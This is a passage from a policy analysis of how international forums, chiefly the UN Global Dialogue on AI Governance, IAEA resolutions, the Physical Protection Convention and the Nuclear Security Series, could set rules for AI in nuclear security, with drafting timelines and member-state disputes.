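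If the few countries with laboratories write the rules, they may require tests that other regulators cannot carry out. A regulator with three inspectors would then have to trust the supplier's certificate. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources even in countries with no reactor, so the problem extends well beyond states with nuclear plants. A forum could pay for travel, as the General Assembly encourages donors to do for the UN panel, and ask whether each proposed test is feasible for a small authority.

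Makers of open-weight models are the second group to be overlooked. They publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Case Lackner and Kara point out that a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards in such a model. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. An agreement among companies that keep their models on their own servers would push attackers towards the open ones. It could still be useful, but no plant should relax its defences because of it. A convener who wants these developers to attend should ask for things they can do, such as testing a model before release, since they cannot monitor its use afterwards.

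The third gap is states outside the treaties, and which states are left out depends on the treaty a forum works under. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT but do belong to the Physical Protection Convention, so a meeting of the Convention's parties can include three nuclear-armed states that a meeting of NPT parties would leave out. North Korea belongs to neither the Convention nor the IAEA, and 27 of the Convention's parties had not joined its Amendment by July 2025. A rule drafted under the Amendment would leave out North Korea and those 27 parties unless the forum also published it as voluntary guidance that any government could use.

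### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, adopted without a vote, also created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments, companies and civil society. The resolution limits both the Dialogue and the scientific panel to "the non-military domain", so the Dialogue could discuss AI at a power plant but not AI in nuclear command and control. A separate General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI and excludes civilian AI.

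The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Nuclear matters do not seem to have played any part. The official themes, which the UN set beforehand, included human rights and safe, trustworthy AI. The Co-Chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise and its wider implications, the divide between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. A delegate may have mentioned nuclear plants in a speech, but the subject did not reach the main conclusions. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), three legal scholars who read the participants'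 statements report finding very little about a forum for risks to peace or security.

Nuclear security has also received little attention in the UN's other AI discussions. The panel's preliminary report warns that models might help private actors with "biological or other threats". When France convened a Security Council briefing on frontier AI in September 2026, it argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

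The case for using the Dialogue is that it includes developers and digital ministries, which seldom deal with nuclear regulators. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see it as a rare opportunity for cooperation while other avenues are shrinking. The scientific panel could be even more useful. It is allowed to issue thematic briefs and consult outside experts, so it could assess what current models would add to an attacker's abilities, which few nuclear regulators can do for themselves.

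But the Dialogue is a weak place to make rules. It meets for at most two days a year and ends in a Co-Chairs' summary. The second session is due in New York in May 2027. Its Co-Chairs must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, and a government that wants nuclear security among them would have to raise it in those consultations. The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies at its following session. The United States has said that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", and a US representative quoted by the Inquirer criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the panel.

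Opponents of a nuclear item at the Dialogue could object that it would duplicate the work of the IAEA, which already has a mandate, specialist staff and procedures for handling confidential information. Two sets of guidance might conflict, letting governments pick the weaker one, and small delegations would have another meeting to cover. These are convincing reasons not to write plant rules at the Dialogue, but they apply much less to a brief from the scientific panel on frontier models, whose developers are mostly not covered by nuclear rules. The panel could sensibly assess the models and leave the IAEA's member states to decide what nuclear operators should do about them.

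### An AI observatory for the nuclear sector

Verma and Williams propose a different kind of forum, an observatory that would start by collecting facts. Every year it would survey researchers, practitioners, regulators and students around the world about how they use AI. It would also interview some of them, initially through contacts in the United States and Australia, and publish the results on a website along with news of regulation. Verma and Williams base the proposal on an existing observatory for gene editing.

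Workshops would then bring together AI experts, nuclear experts and members of the public, with the eventual aim of reaching consensus on norms. Verma and Williams suggest a confidential review board for uses of AI that companies or plants cannot disclose. The board would publish only recommendations and summaries of trends.

They call the approach anticipatory governance, meaning a society's capacity to notice early signs of how a technology is developing and act before harm occurs. Their example is Fukushima, where engineers decided the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, decades before the 2011 accident. Choices about AI in reactors now being designed could also have effects decades later.

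The best argument for the observatory is that nobody has a reliable count of how AI is used in nuclear work. Verma and Williams write that it is spreading rapidly, while Lackner writes that its use in nuclear infrastructure is mainly administrative so far. Both may be right, since Verma and Williams include students and researchers who use chatbots for reports, and one Canadian operator has built its own assistant with Microsoft. A forum could use a survey that separated office work from access control and reactor operation to see which rules are urgent. The observatory would also cover safety, security and safeguards together, which suits software that affects all three.

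A voluntary survey is likely to draw replies mostly from people who are proud of their AI, while an employee who pastes plant documents into a public chatbot has good reason not to reply. A detailed public list of which plant uses which system would help an attacker. The review board could reduce that danger, but operators would need to know who sits on it, which country's secrecy law applies and who pays for it. Verma and Williams warn that industry can capture a regulator, and a board that depends on operators for information would run the same risk.

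The criticism that the observatory would duplicate the IAEA's work is partly fair. The ethics group at the IAEA's 2021 meeting had already asked the agency to support an observatory, and the agency can approach governments through established channels. But an academic body can question researchers and suppliers directly, without waiting for their governments to approve the answers, and can publish findings that embarrass a member state. The overlap would become a problem at the final workshops, when the observatory would begin to agree on its own norms. It would do better to give its data to regulators and the IAEA and let them write the rules, at least until its survey has enough replies from outside the United States and Australia.

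## Getting a mandate from governments at the IAEA

The IAEA's staff, the Secretariat, need authority from the member states before they can spend much time or money on AI. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, sets priorities in its yearly resolution on nuclear security. The Board of Governors, whose 35 members meet several times a year, approves a Nuclear Security Plan every four years. Anyone who wants the IAEA to work on rules for AI has to get AI into the resolution or the plan, in wording strong enough to justify the work.

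### One paragraph out of 69

IAEA member states mentioned AI twice in their September 2024 resolution, GC(68)/RES/9. In the preamble, which gives reasons but makes no requests, they noted its "potential benefits and challenges". In paragraph 6 of the 69 that follow, they asked the Secretariat to continue identifying the benefits and challenges of AI "in support of nuclear security", explore the possibility of technical assistance to states that ask for it, and keep member states informed of any progress.

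Almost every phrase narrows the Secretariat's task. It must act "in close consultation with Member States", so governments can slow down a study they dislike. It need only explore the possibility of assistance, and could conclude that none is possible. The phrase "in support of nuclear security" fits AI that helps guards, such as a camera system, better than AI that helps a thief, such as a chatbot. Paragraph 5 is more useful for work on attackers who use AI, because in it the states encourage the Secretariat to keep up with new technology "with a view to developing guidance" on evolving threats.

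Paragraph 6 doesn't ask for guidance on AI, ethical principles, a survey of how plants use AI, or contact with the companies that build frontier models. It sets no deadline and asks nothing of the member states themselves. The last paragraph of the resolution tells the Secretariat to do everything "within available resources", which means without new money. Computer security received much fuller treatment in the same text:

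| Kind of request | AI | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Continue identifying benefits and challenges | Consider the recommendations of a 2023 conference |
| Guidance | None requested | Develop "appropriate guidance" |
| Training and assistance | Explore whether to offer it | Provide training courses and help states on request |
| Meetings | None requested | Bring experts and policymakers together |
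| Action by states | None requested | Take effective measures against cyber-attacks |

A government that wants a stronger AI mandate could reuse the wording on computer security that the other governments have already accepted. That wording would cover an intruder who tampers with a plant's face-recognition software, but not a monitoring program that wrongly flags an employee. The government would therefore also have to ask for guidance on testing, human review and complaints.

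There was a case for starting with a weak text, since governments that disagree about what AI rules should contain can still agree to study the matter. Governments also lacked a shared vocabulary. The preamble bases the resolution's terms on the Nuclear Security Series, which did not yet address AI directly.

The word "continue" in paragraph 6 shows that the work was under way before 2024, and the IAEA held its technical meeting on AI in 2021. The General Conference adopted another nuclear security resolution in September 2025, which the IAEA's *General Conference Documents* list as GC(69)/RES/8. It remains the latest because the 2026 session did not agree on one.

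### The Nuclear Security Plan

The Secretariat has interpreted paragraph 6 broadly. In the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), Director General Rafael Grossi lists the paragraphs of the 2024 resolution that support each activity. He cites paragraph 6 for a research project on the computer security of AI, a technical document on AI in nuclear installations, and the agency's part in a January 2025 workshop in Riyadh on AI and regulation. The resolution names none of these activities, but he also cites paragraph 5 for each, so the work could probably have gone ahead even if the resolution hadn't mentioned AI. Paragraph 6 is mainly useful politically, because it makes it hard for any government to complain that the members never asked for work on AI.

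The Nuclear Security Plan and the agency's budget set timelines and performance indicators for priorities. The Board approved the plan for 2022–2025 in September 2021, and the General Conference took note of it the same month. The Secretariat intended to submit the plan for 2026–2029 to the Board in September 2025. Member states had asked to be consulted on it and had also asked the Secretariat to explore a future process "under the leadership of Member States", which suggests some of them wanted tighter control.

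While the new plan was in draft, Grossi wrote that the agency would continue to support the exploration of AI applications and help ensure their secure use in nuclear technology. This commits the IAEA to keep working on AI, but not to any particular product. At the Board in March 2026, the EU (2026) welcomed the agency's AI events and asked what a symposium on AI and nuclear energy held the previous December would mean for the programme. It also wanted "a more developed overview" of the risks. The EU is a major donor to this work, and its questions suggest that the plan had not settled these points clearly.

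Other governments want to move more slowly. In *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), Iran's delegation told the Board in September that member states had not yet fully examined or understood the technical, legal and operational implications of AI in nuclear security. It said that decisions on activities, including guidance, required the "meaningful participation of States". The overview the EU wants would provide much of the examination that Iran says is missing, so both might accept an open study by the Secretariat, with comments from all member states. The study would need a deadline, because the demand for participation could otherwise delay guidance indefinitely.

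An AI project needs funding as well as a clear mandate. The IAEA's security work depends on its regular budget and on the Nuclear Security Fund, to which states contribute. The EU has given nearly €67 million to this work since 2003, most recently €7.2 million, and it told the Board that some security subprogrammes still had a significant shortfall. An AI project with a donor is therefore likely to start sooner than one with only a mandate. A sponsor would do well to pledge money when it submits the draft text, though other states may suspect that the donor will also choose the subject.

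### The ministerial conference of 2024

Ministers could give work on AI political backing at the IAEA's International Conference on Nuclear Security. The May 2024 session drew more than 2,000 registered participants from 142 countries, according to the IAEA's *Co-Presidents' Report* (2024). Delegations had negotiated a declaration for months beforehand, but it failed, although many agreed with its main points. The Co-Presidents, Tim Watts of Australia and Sungat Yessimkhanov of Kazakhstan, presented their own statement in its place at the opening and asked governments to align themselves with it in their national speeches.

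That was a sensible way to save the text. A government could support it publicly without any other government's consent, and anyone can check the speeches to see which governments did. The result still carries less weight than a declaration, because the governments that said nothing have not accepted any of it.

The Co-Presidents did not say who had objected to the declaration or why. One recurring dispute in IAEA negotiations in those years was over attacks on nuclear facilities. In *Statement by H.E. Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2025), said that Iran and several other delegations had tried for years to get a ban on such attacks into the agency's documents, but that "certain parties" had repeatedly prevented consensus. He made the same complaint about the new Nuclear Security Plan. The dispute may have contributed to the objections to the declaration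 in May 2024, but Najafi did not mention the conference.

Member states have asked for a ministerial conference every four years, so the next is due in 2028. They also recorded their hope for an agreed declaration there. If they again fail to reach consensus on the declaration, an AI clause in it would not be adopted, even if every state supported that clause.

The technical sessions offer a safer route. After the 2024 conference, the Secretariat surveyed participants and asked the chairs of the technical sessions for their main ideas. It then took the conference's outcomes into account when drafting the plan for 2026–2029. A good session on AI in 2028 could influence the next plan in the same way, even if the ministers reach no agreement.

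### How disputes over Ukraine and Iran spread

Member states regularly vote on the war in Ukraine. In September 2025, the General Conference adopted a resolution on Ukraine's nuclear plants by 62 votes to 7, with 46 abstentions, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian MFA welcomes adoption of IAEA resolution on nuclear safety* (2025). Nearly half of the participating delegations did not support it.

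In March 2026 the Board voted 20 to 4, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution on attacks against the power grid that supplies Ukraine's nuclear plants, according to *The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a resolution* (2026) by Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company. The United States voted against a Ukraine resolution at the Board for the first time, although the wording was milder than before. The US government called the text "unnecessary" and said it did not advance peace, according to Babel's *Reuters: The US, Russia vote against IAEA resolution*. Until then, a sponsor of a compromise could assume that Washington and the European governments would be on the same side.

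A second series of resolutions concerns Iran. The Board adopted one on 10 June 2026, published in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 9 September the Iranian state broadcaster, Press TV, reported Tehran's warning that an IAEA resolution would hasten the collapse of the non-proliferation regime (*Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime*, 2026). The General Conference opened five days later. By its fourth day Iran was calling for the suspension of US membership, according to a RIA Novosti headline.

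A majority can pass resolutions like these over the objections of the states concerned. But member states try to agree on every word of the nuclear security resolution, so a government that has just lost a vote on Ukraine or Iran can withhold its agreement. Najafi, speaking for Iran, told the Board in 2025 that it was impossible to discuss nuclear safety and security without mentioning the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian sites that June.

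The disputes also appear in the nuclear security resolution itself. The 2024 text refers to attacks on nuclear facilities, Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant and guidance for armed conflict, partly with the caveat "without prejudice to the views of Member States". Because AI is covered in the same resolution, failure to agree on the paragraphs about war would also block the AI paragraph, even if no one opposes that paragraph.

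That may have happened in September 2026, when the five usual resolutions all failed. In a message reported by RIA Novosti, Russia's mission in Vienna blamed no one and gave no cause. It noted that the session had ended about 20 hours earlier than the previous year's, when delegates left towards dawn on Saturday. The conference could still adopt texts, since it passed Egypt's resolution on safeguards in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026).

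The failure probably does not end the AI work already under way. Paragraph 6 has no expiry date, and the agency had prepared its budget for 2026 and 2027 before the session. New work is harder to start because the Secretariat has no fresh instruction to cite if a government objects.

One remedy would be a short resolution on AI alone, which disputes over the war could not delay so easily. Egypt's success shows that a text with a determined sponsor can pass when the larger package fails. But a separate text could force governments that have never taken a position on AI to vote on it, probably along the same lines as on Ukraine, and they might feel bound by that vote in later years. It therefore makes sense only if the sponsor has checked beforehand that almost nobody will oppose it. Otherwise, the sponsor may have to withdraw it. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference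 with key nuclear resolutions* reports that Iran, Russia and China withdrew a draft in 2025 under American pressure.

### Amending the Physical Protection Convention or interpreting it

A resolution can direct the Secretariat but cannot oblige a state to test its AI. To create that obligation, governments would have to use the Physical Protection Convention, either by amending it again or by agreeing that its existing principles already apply to AI.

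Nilsson favours the existing principles. She argues that the treaties set goals and leave the methods to each state, so their principles are "general enough to conceptually include AI". She cites the principles on threat evaluation, quality assurance and defence in depth. Defence in depth implies that an operator should not rely on one AI system to stop an intruder. Using the same model in two layers would also be unwise, since one trick might defeat both.

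Her second argument is that revising a convention takes years, during which AI will change so much that the effort may no longer be sound or necessary. The 2005 Amendment supports her argument. Parties began the process in 1999, and the Amendment entered into force in 2016. If they began on AI in 2027 and moved at the same speed, the rule would take effect in about 2044. Even then it would bind only the states that had ratified it.

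A critic could reply that principles this general are almost impossible to break, because parties must apply them only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable" and each government judges that for itself. Suppose one state requires a guard to confirm every entry to a plutonium store, while another lets face-recognition software open the door without a guard. Both could claim to follow the principles. Inspectors in the second state would have no treaty provision to cite against the practice, and neighbouring states would have little basis for a complaint.

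The critic could also argue that speed matters less than Nilsson supposes. Test methods and error rates go out of date quickly, but a rule about responsibility need not. "A person must authorise access to the most dangerous material" would mean the same thing whichever model the plant had bought. The 1979 text distinguishes guards from electronic devices, and that distinction is still understandable. If amendments take 17 years, governments also have a reason to begin early, before an incident forces them to negotiate in a hurry.

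The principles also have gaps that interpretation cannot fill. They usually place no duties on the companies that build frontier models, and they do not protect employees from unfair monitoring.

Nilsson still has the better case for the next few years. In 1999 parties had to amend the Convention because its duty of protection covered only international transport and could not be interpreted to include a domestic power plant. The amended treaty already covers AI in a plant's cameras. Governments also don't yet agree on which decisions need a person, so an amendment drafted now would probably be as vague as the principles. But the critic's objection about self-judgement is still strong, and the parties would have to answer it by writing down a common interpretation.

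Under the law of treaties, a later agreement among the parties about what a treaty means is taken into account in interpreting it. The parties to the Amendment could therefore state jointly that threat evaluation covers attackers who use AI, and that quality assurance covers the testing of AI in protective systems. This statement would not need ratification, but it would need broad agreement, ideally from every party, so states could obstruct it as they can a ministerial declaration.

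### The conference of the parties in April 2027

The obvious place for that statement is the second conference of the parties to the Amendment, which meets in Vienna in April 2027. Article 16 of the Convention tasks these conferences with reviewing whether the treaty is adequate under current circumstances, so they can discuss AI without a change of mandate. According to the IAEA, the Secretariat had begun preparations by mid-2025. Member states have asked it to take into account the outcome document of the first conference, held in 2022.

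Experts discussed the second conference at a technical session in May 2024. According to the IAEA, they considered how to evaluate whether the amended Convention is adequate, and one suggestion was a framework for regularly reviewing and adapting it. Regular review would partly address the complaint that amendment is too slow, because parties could update their common interpretation without amending the treaty. Some governments may resist regular review because they fear that new interpretations would create obligations their parliaments never approved.

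The parties could also improve an existing procedure. Each must send the IAEA the laws and regulations that give effect to the Convention, and the IAEA passes them on to the others. In 2024 the General Conference reminded parties to do this "without further delay". The 2027 conference could ask governments to mark any provisions on AI, including rules on who must approve its use and how often operators must test it. Regulators would then see where practice differs without anyone having to disclose a plant's defences.

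Disputes from the General Conference may well return in April, since Russia and the United States have both joined the Amendment. But the parties produced an outcome document in 2022, even though Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year. A sponsor should circulate a short AI text well before the conference opens. Article 16 requires at least five years between conferences, so if the parties leave AI out in 2027, they cannot review the treaty again before 2032.

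## Writing technical guidance at the IAEA

Even if the parties agree in April 2027 that the Convention covers AI, a plant manager will need to know how to test a camera system before relying on it. Member states work out such details in the Nuclear Security Series. Most of its documents need neither a General Conference resolution nor the Board's approval, so drafting can continue in a year like 2026, when the General Conference fails to agree on its usual resolutions.

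### Four levels and fourteen steps

The top document in the series, the Fundamentals (NSS 20), sets out the objective and twelve essential elements of a state's nuclear security system. Three Recommendations sit below it: NSS 13 for nuclear material and facilities, NSS 14 for other radioactive material, and NSS 15 for material outside regulatory control, such as a stolen source. Implementing Guides, whose numbers end in G, explain how to carry out the recommendations. Technical Guidance, marked T, describes methods.

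The level of an IAEA publication determines how specific its rules on AI can be. In the Recommendations, member states could ask operators to test their protection systems regularly. An Implementing Guide could describe a test programme for software that learns from data. The programme's staged intrusions, lighting conditions and acceptable error rates would have to go into Technical Guidance.

The Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, which any member state may join, decides which documents the Secretariat should write or revise and reviews the drafts. Its membership grew from 64 to 71 states when its fifth term began in 2024, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025). The committee usually meets twice a year. The June 2025 meeting had 74 participants from 49 countries and five international organisations, according to the *Chair's report* (2025) by the World Nuclear Transport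 Institute, an industry body. Many members were therefore absent, and more than half of the IAEA's member states do not belong to the committee. These states can influence a text mainly when the Secretariat sends the draft to all member states for comment.

Each document starts with a Document Preparation Profile, a plan that sets out why the document is needed, what it will cover and when each step should happen. The table shows the schedules for the four top-level documents and for NSS 33-T, the technical guidance on computer security of control systems. The top-level schedule comes from the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024) for NSS 13, and the other three documents have almost the same timetable. The NSS 33-T schedule comes from the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) for that document.

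| Steps | What happens | NSS 13, 14, 15 and 20 | NSS 33-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Secretariat writes the plan, committee approves it | August to December 2024 | Mid-2025 to March 2026 |
| 5 | Experts and Secretariat write the draft | January 2025 to February 2027 | 2026 |
| 6–7 | Secretariat and committee review it | March to June 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| 8 | All member states may comment | July to October 2027 | Second half of 2027 |
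| 9 | Secretariat answers the comments | November 2027 to February 2028 | Early 2028 |
| 10–11 | Second review and committee approval | March to June 2028 | First half of 2028 |
| 12 | Decision on further consultation, editing | July to December 2028 | Third quarter of 2028 |
| 13 | Board approval | March 2029, NSS 20 only | Not required |
| 14 | Publication | Second quarter of 2029 | First half of 2029 |

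The Board approves only the Fundamentals (NSS 20), which exposes them to the disputes over Ukraine and Iran at the end of the process. Technical guidance avoids that risk, which is a good reason to put the first detailed rules on AI there.

These schedules are plans, and the revision of the information security guide, NSS 23-G, gives some idea of the actual pace. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022) for the revision dates from March 2022, and the draft reached the second committee review in mid-2025. Definitions were still one source of dispute. A reviewer objected to citing the IAEA's joint safety and security glossary because the committee had never approved it, and the Secretariat replied that it had removed the references (IAEA (2025)). Drafters of AI guidance should expect similar arguments over terms such as "AI system" and "human control", for which the series has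 no agreed definitions.

### A limited revision that will take ten years

Member states began reviewing the top-level documents in 2019. More than 100 participants from over 60 states took part in three meetings on NSS 13, and the committee recommended a limited revision at the end of 2020. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024) for NSS 20 records a first meeting of 21 experts in 2019, two meetings with more than 80 participants each in 2022, and a survey with 98 open-ended questions. The committee approved the revision of all four documents in December 2024.

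By June 2025 the Secretariat had held eight consultancy meetings of invited experts, two for each document. It scheduled a third round for August and a wider technical meeting for October. In early 2026 *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, a status page kept by the German technical safety organisation GRS, still listed NSS 13 at the drafting step, which was in line with the schedule.

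The plans for NSS 13 and NSS 20 do not mention AI. Under both plans, drafters are to consider adding a limited amount of text on emerging threats and on new technologies "that could be used to strengthen nuclear security systems", while keeping the documents technology-neutral. Before making any change, they must also check whether the existing language is broad enough to leave the details to a lower-level document. The drafts may therefore mention AI, but probably in no more than a sentence or two.

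Even one sentence in NSS 13 would matter, because many states refer to the document in their national laws and export conditions. States have revised the text since the 1970s, and the planned 18-year gap between the 2011 edition and the next would be the longest so far. If the drafters leave out the testing of software that learns from data, another chance to add it may not come until the 2040s.

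People outside government are already trying to influence the drafts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, brought together more than 30 nuclear security leaders from 22 countries in Addis Ababa in July 2025, partly to develop stronger recommendations (NTI's *Participants in 18th Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities Sound the Alarm* (2025)). Peter Bryant, chief executive of the transport industry's institute, chairs the NSS 14 revision, according to WNTI (2025). He presumably knows better than most diplomats what carriers can do in practice. But the institute's members would have to comply with rules based on the text, so the committee should check whether the draft is too lenient on them.

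### The plan that names AI

The plan for revising NSS 33-T contains the clearest commitment in the series to address AI. The current edition, published in 2018, does not cover AI. The new one will cover operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, alarms and gates. The IAEA wrote in the plan that the revision would examine the security implications of introducing AI, cloud computing, wireless equipment and remote operation.

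This would cover an attacker who tampers with the face-recognition software at a gate, since the proposed contents include physical protection systems. It would not settle whether the software is allowed to reject one group of employees more often than another, or what an employee can do after a false alert. The plan also does not mention attackers who use AI models to find weaknesses in a plant's software. Drafters could cover such attackers when they clarify how a design basis threat applies to computer security, one of the listed possible topics.

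The IAEA's *Computer Security of Operational Technologies and Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2025) includes the Secretariat's replies to committee members' comments on an earlier version, several of which asked for more on AI. Finland's regulator asked for AI to be named in the scope, and the Secretariat agreed. ENISS, which represents European nuclear operators, wanted it named in the objective as well, but the Secretariat declined to give examples of new technologies there, apparently so that the text would not date as quickly. ENISS also proposed guidance on using machine learning to detect insiders and advanced attackers from unusual behaviour. The Secretariat kept only the heading, "Behavioral Monitoring & Anomaly Detection", so it is not yet clear whether the guidance will encourage such monitoring, restrict it or leave it out.

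Canada's reviewer suggested that drafting might need to continue beyond 2026. He called the scope ambitious because earlier consensus guidance on computer security had covered nuclear facilities and nuclear material, while the new edition would also cover other radioactive material and material outside regulatory control. He cautioned that experts in those areas may be hard to find, and agreement even harder to reach. The Secretariat accepted the comment, but the plan it issued three weeks later still allowed one year for drafting. In April 2026, GRS's *Computer Security of Operational Technologies and Instrumentation and Control Systems* reported that the revision was at Step 4, the last step before drafting.

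### What four IAEA forums discussed and adopted

Ideas for guidance often come from meetings that adopt nothing themselves. The case for revising NSS 33-T came from a technical meeting in 2022, followed by a workshop and a conference on computer security in 2023. Invited experts wrote a detailed justification in September 2024, the committee agreed to the revision in 2025, and publication should follow in 2029. A suggestion from a 2023 conference would then have taken about six years to become guidance, and at that pace one from a 2026 conference would be published around 2032.

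The technical meeting on AI for nuclear security, held in Vienna and online from 20 to 24 October 2025, had the most relevant agenda of the meetings. According to the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on the Application of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security*, participants had to be designated by a member state or belong to an invited organisation, so AI developers could not register independently. The topics included threat detection, computer security, cameras and access control. Under risk mitigation, the programme listed biased training data, attacks on AI models, over-reliance on automated decisions and "ethical frameworks for the adoption of AI technologies". Under international collaboration, it listed strategies to harmonise regulatory frameworks, improve data sharing and address uses of AI that could also serve attackers.

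These topics were on the programme, but no ethical framework or common regulation is known to have come out of the meeting, and producing one was not its purpose. The IAEA's stated objective was to encourage exchange among experts and "promote the use" of AI in nuclear security. That objective suits people presenting AI systems better than people who doubt that plants should buy them. The working group on ethics at the IAEA's 2021 meeting had asked for guidelines, and four years later ethical frameworks were still a topic for discussion.

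The research project on the computer security of AI applications, announced the same month, has a more concrete task. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* reports that participants will develop protective measures, AI-based assessment tools, training, and ways to identify vulnerabilities in AI systems. Research organisations from all member states could submit proposals. The IAEA has adopted the project but, so far, none of its results. IAEA research projects usually run for several years, so the final results could come too late for the NSS 33-T draft, which the committee is due to approve in the first half of 2028. The Secretariat could still inform the draft by sending interim findings to the drafters before member states comment in the second half of 2027.

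The International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Energy, held at the IAEA in December 2025, drew 252 registered organisations. It focused on how nuclear power could supply AI data centres and how AI could help build and run reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*. Security was mentioned as one of the standards that nuclear energy must maintain while it expands. The symposium's size is not evidence of progress on security rules, since a meeting on AI and nuclear energy can attract companies that would never attend a committee on physical security.

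The IAEA's third conference on computer security, CyberCon26, took place in Vienna from 11 to 15 May 2026, following those of 2015 and 2023. According to the IAEA's *International Conference on Computer Security in the Nuclear World*, it was open to regulators, police, operators, research institutes, technology companies and non-governmental organisations. It aimed to assess emerging technologies, identify priorities and find joint projects. The organisers discouraged participants from discussing sensitive information, so it was a poor place to compare real attacks or plants' false-alarm rates.

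The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research institute, ran a panel there on regulating AI. According to VCDNP (2026), the panel discussed new models that are good at finding software vulnerabilities, and how hard it is to verify a system whose reasoning an inspector cannot follow. Panellists wanted regulators to encourage designs that are secure from the outset and keep working when a component fails. In a separate session, Mara Zarka recommended, among other things, that organisations teach all their staff about the use and risks of AI. These were the views of individual speakers, and the conference does not appear to have adopted any text on AI.

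### Whether IAEA guidance now covers AI

Nilsson stated in April 2025 that no IAEA standard or guidance dealt directly with AI, and this still appears to be true of the Nuclear Security Series. That spring, the IAEA's *Nuclear security guidance under development* listed 17 documents, none with AI in the title. The revised NSS 33-T is not due before 2029.

Nilsson's statement is out of date for IAEA publications outside the series. The IAEA's 70-page *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) deals directly with AI in power plants. It belongs to the Nuclear Energy Series, which covers running plants, not protecting them from theft and sabotage. The IAEA's technical document on AI in nuclear installations, still in preparation in mid-2025, will cover research reactors and fuel cycle facilities as well as power plants. Documents of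 this type skip the committee's two reviews, so they can come out sooner, but governments have not agreed to them in the same way.

A sponsor who does not want to wait until 2029 could also propose wording for documents already in progress. One of the 17 covers trustworthiness programmes, the checks that employers make on staff with access to nuclear material. It would be the natural place for a rule that nobody should lose access because of an AI flag alone. Another covers regulatory inspections and could list the test records that inspectors should ask for. Member states can propose these additions while a draft is open for comment, without asking the committee to approve a new document.

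### Slow guidance and fast models

In July 2026, VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* argued that AI is changing cybersecurity too fast for traditional nuclear regulation to keep pace. The timetable for NSS 33-T supports this. Publication is due more than three years after the November 2025 plan, while developers now release new models every few months. The Secretariat's plan does not mention models that find vulnerabilities, but the panel at CyberCon26 was discussing them only six months later.

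The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series provides limited evidence in favor of technology-neutral guidance. Reviewers found that NSS 13 and NSS 20, which contain few technical details, remained largely relevant after years of use. NSS 33-T was more specific, and three years after publication it no longer matched other IAEA guidance. But it became dated partly because the IAEA had rewritten related documents, and governments that have built the top-level texts into their laws have an interest in finding them adequate.

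Neutral wording can also leave inspectors with too little guidance. An instruction to verify a system before use works for an ordinary alarm controller, which engineers can compare with its specification. The same instruction offers little guidance on a machine-learning system, which may behave differently after retraining even though the equipment looks the same.

The speed of AI development is less of a problem for guidance on equipment that plants buy than for guidance on attackers. A reviewer from Poland's nuclear regulator, commenting on NSS 33-T, noted that many facilities still run obsolete operating systems, such as Windows 3.11 from the early 1990s. A plant that installs AI cameras in 2027 may keep them long after the supplier stops supporting their software. Guidance published in 2029 would arrive late but would still apply to most of the cameras' working life. Attackers, however,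 can switch to a better model the day it comes out. Information about their abilities has to reach operators through threat assessments and warnings, because a fourteen-step process is too slow to supply it in time.

For equipment, drafters can specify operators' duties without naming products. They could require an operator to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model or someone moves the cameras or adjusts the alarm threshold. This rule would still apply after many generations of software. It would also avoid some of the argument over fixed intervals, since the timing would depend on changes to the system. Test scenarios and error rates belong in a separate document that the Secretariat could update every year. States may object that such updates would bypass the committee, so the committee should approve the duties and leave only the test methods to the Secretariat.

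The published schedules make failure fairly easy to detect. If the committee has no draft of NSS 33-T to review in the first half of 2027, Canada's warning will have been right. A draft that arrives on time may still not cover AI adequately. The outline has one section on managing the risks of emerging digital technologies, and that section could mention AI only in a list with cloud computing and wireless sensors. Another bad sign would be a second technical meeting with the same topics as in October 2025 and still no proposal for a document on testing, staff monitoring or human review.

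Drafting can also fail when each group of drafters leaves a subject to another. Drafters of the top-level texts are instructed to leave details to lower levels, and NSS 33-T deals with computer security, which can reasonably be read to exclude bias and employees' rights. Unless a member state proposes a document that covers these subjects, they may stay on meeting agendas without ever reaching a regulator as guidance.

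## Agreeing on an approach among national regulators

A regulator that needs rules on AI before 2029 can develop them with a few foreign counterparts. Several small groups of regulators have published joint findings on AI since 2024, but these are not binding on operators.

### Speed and reach

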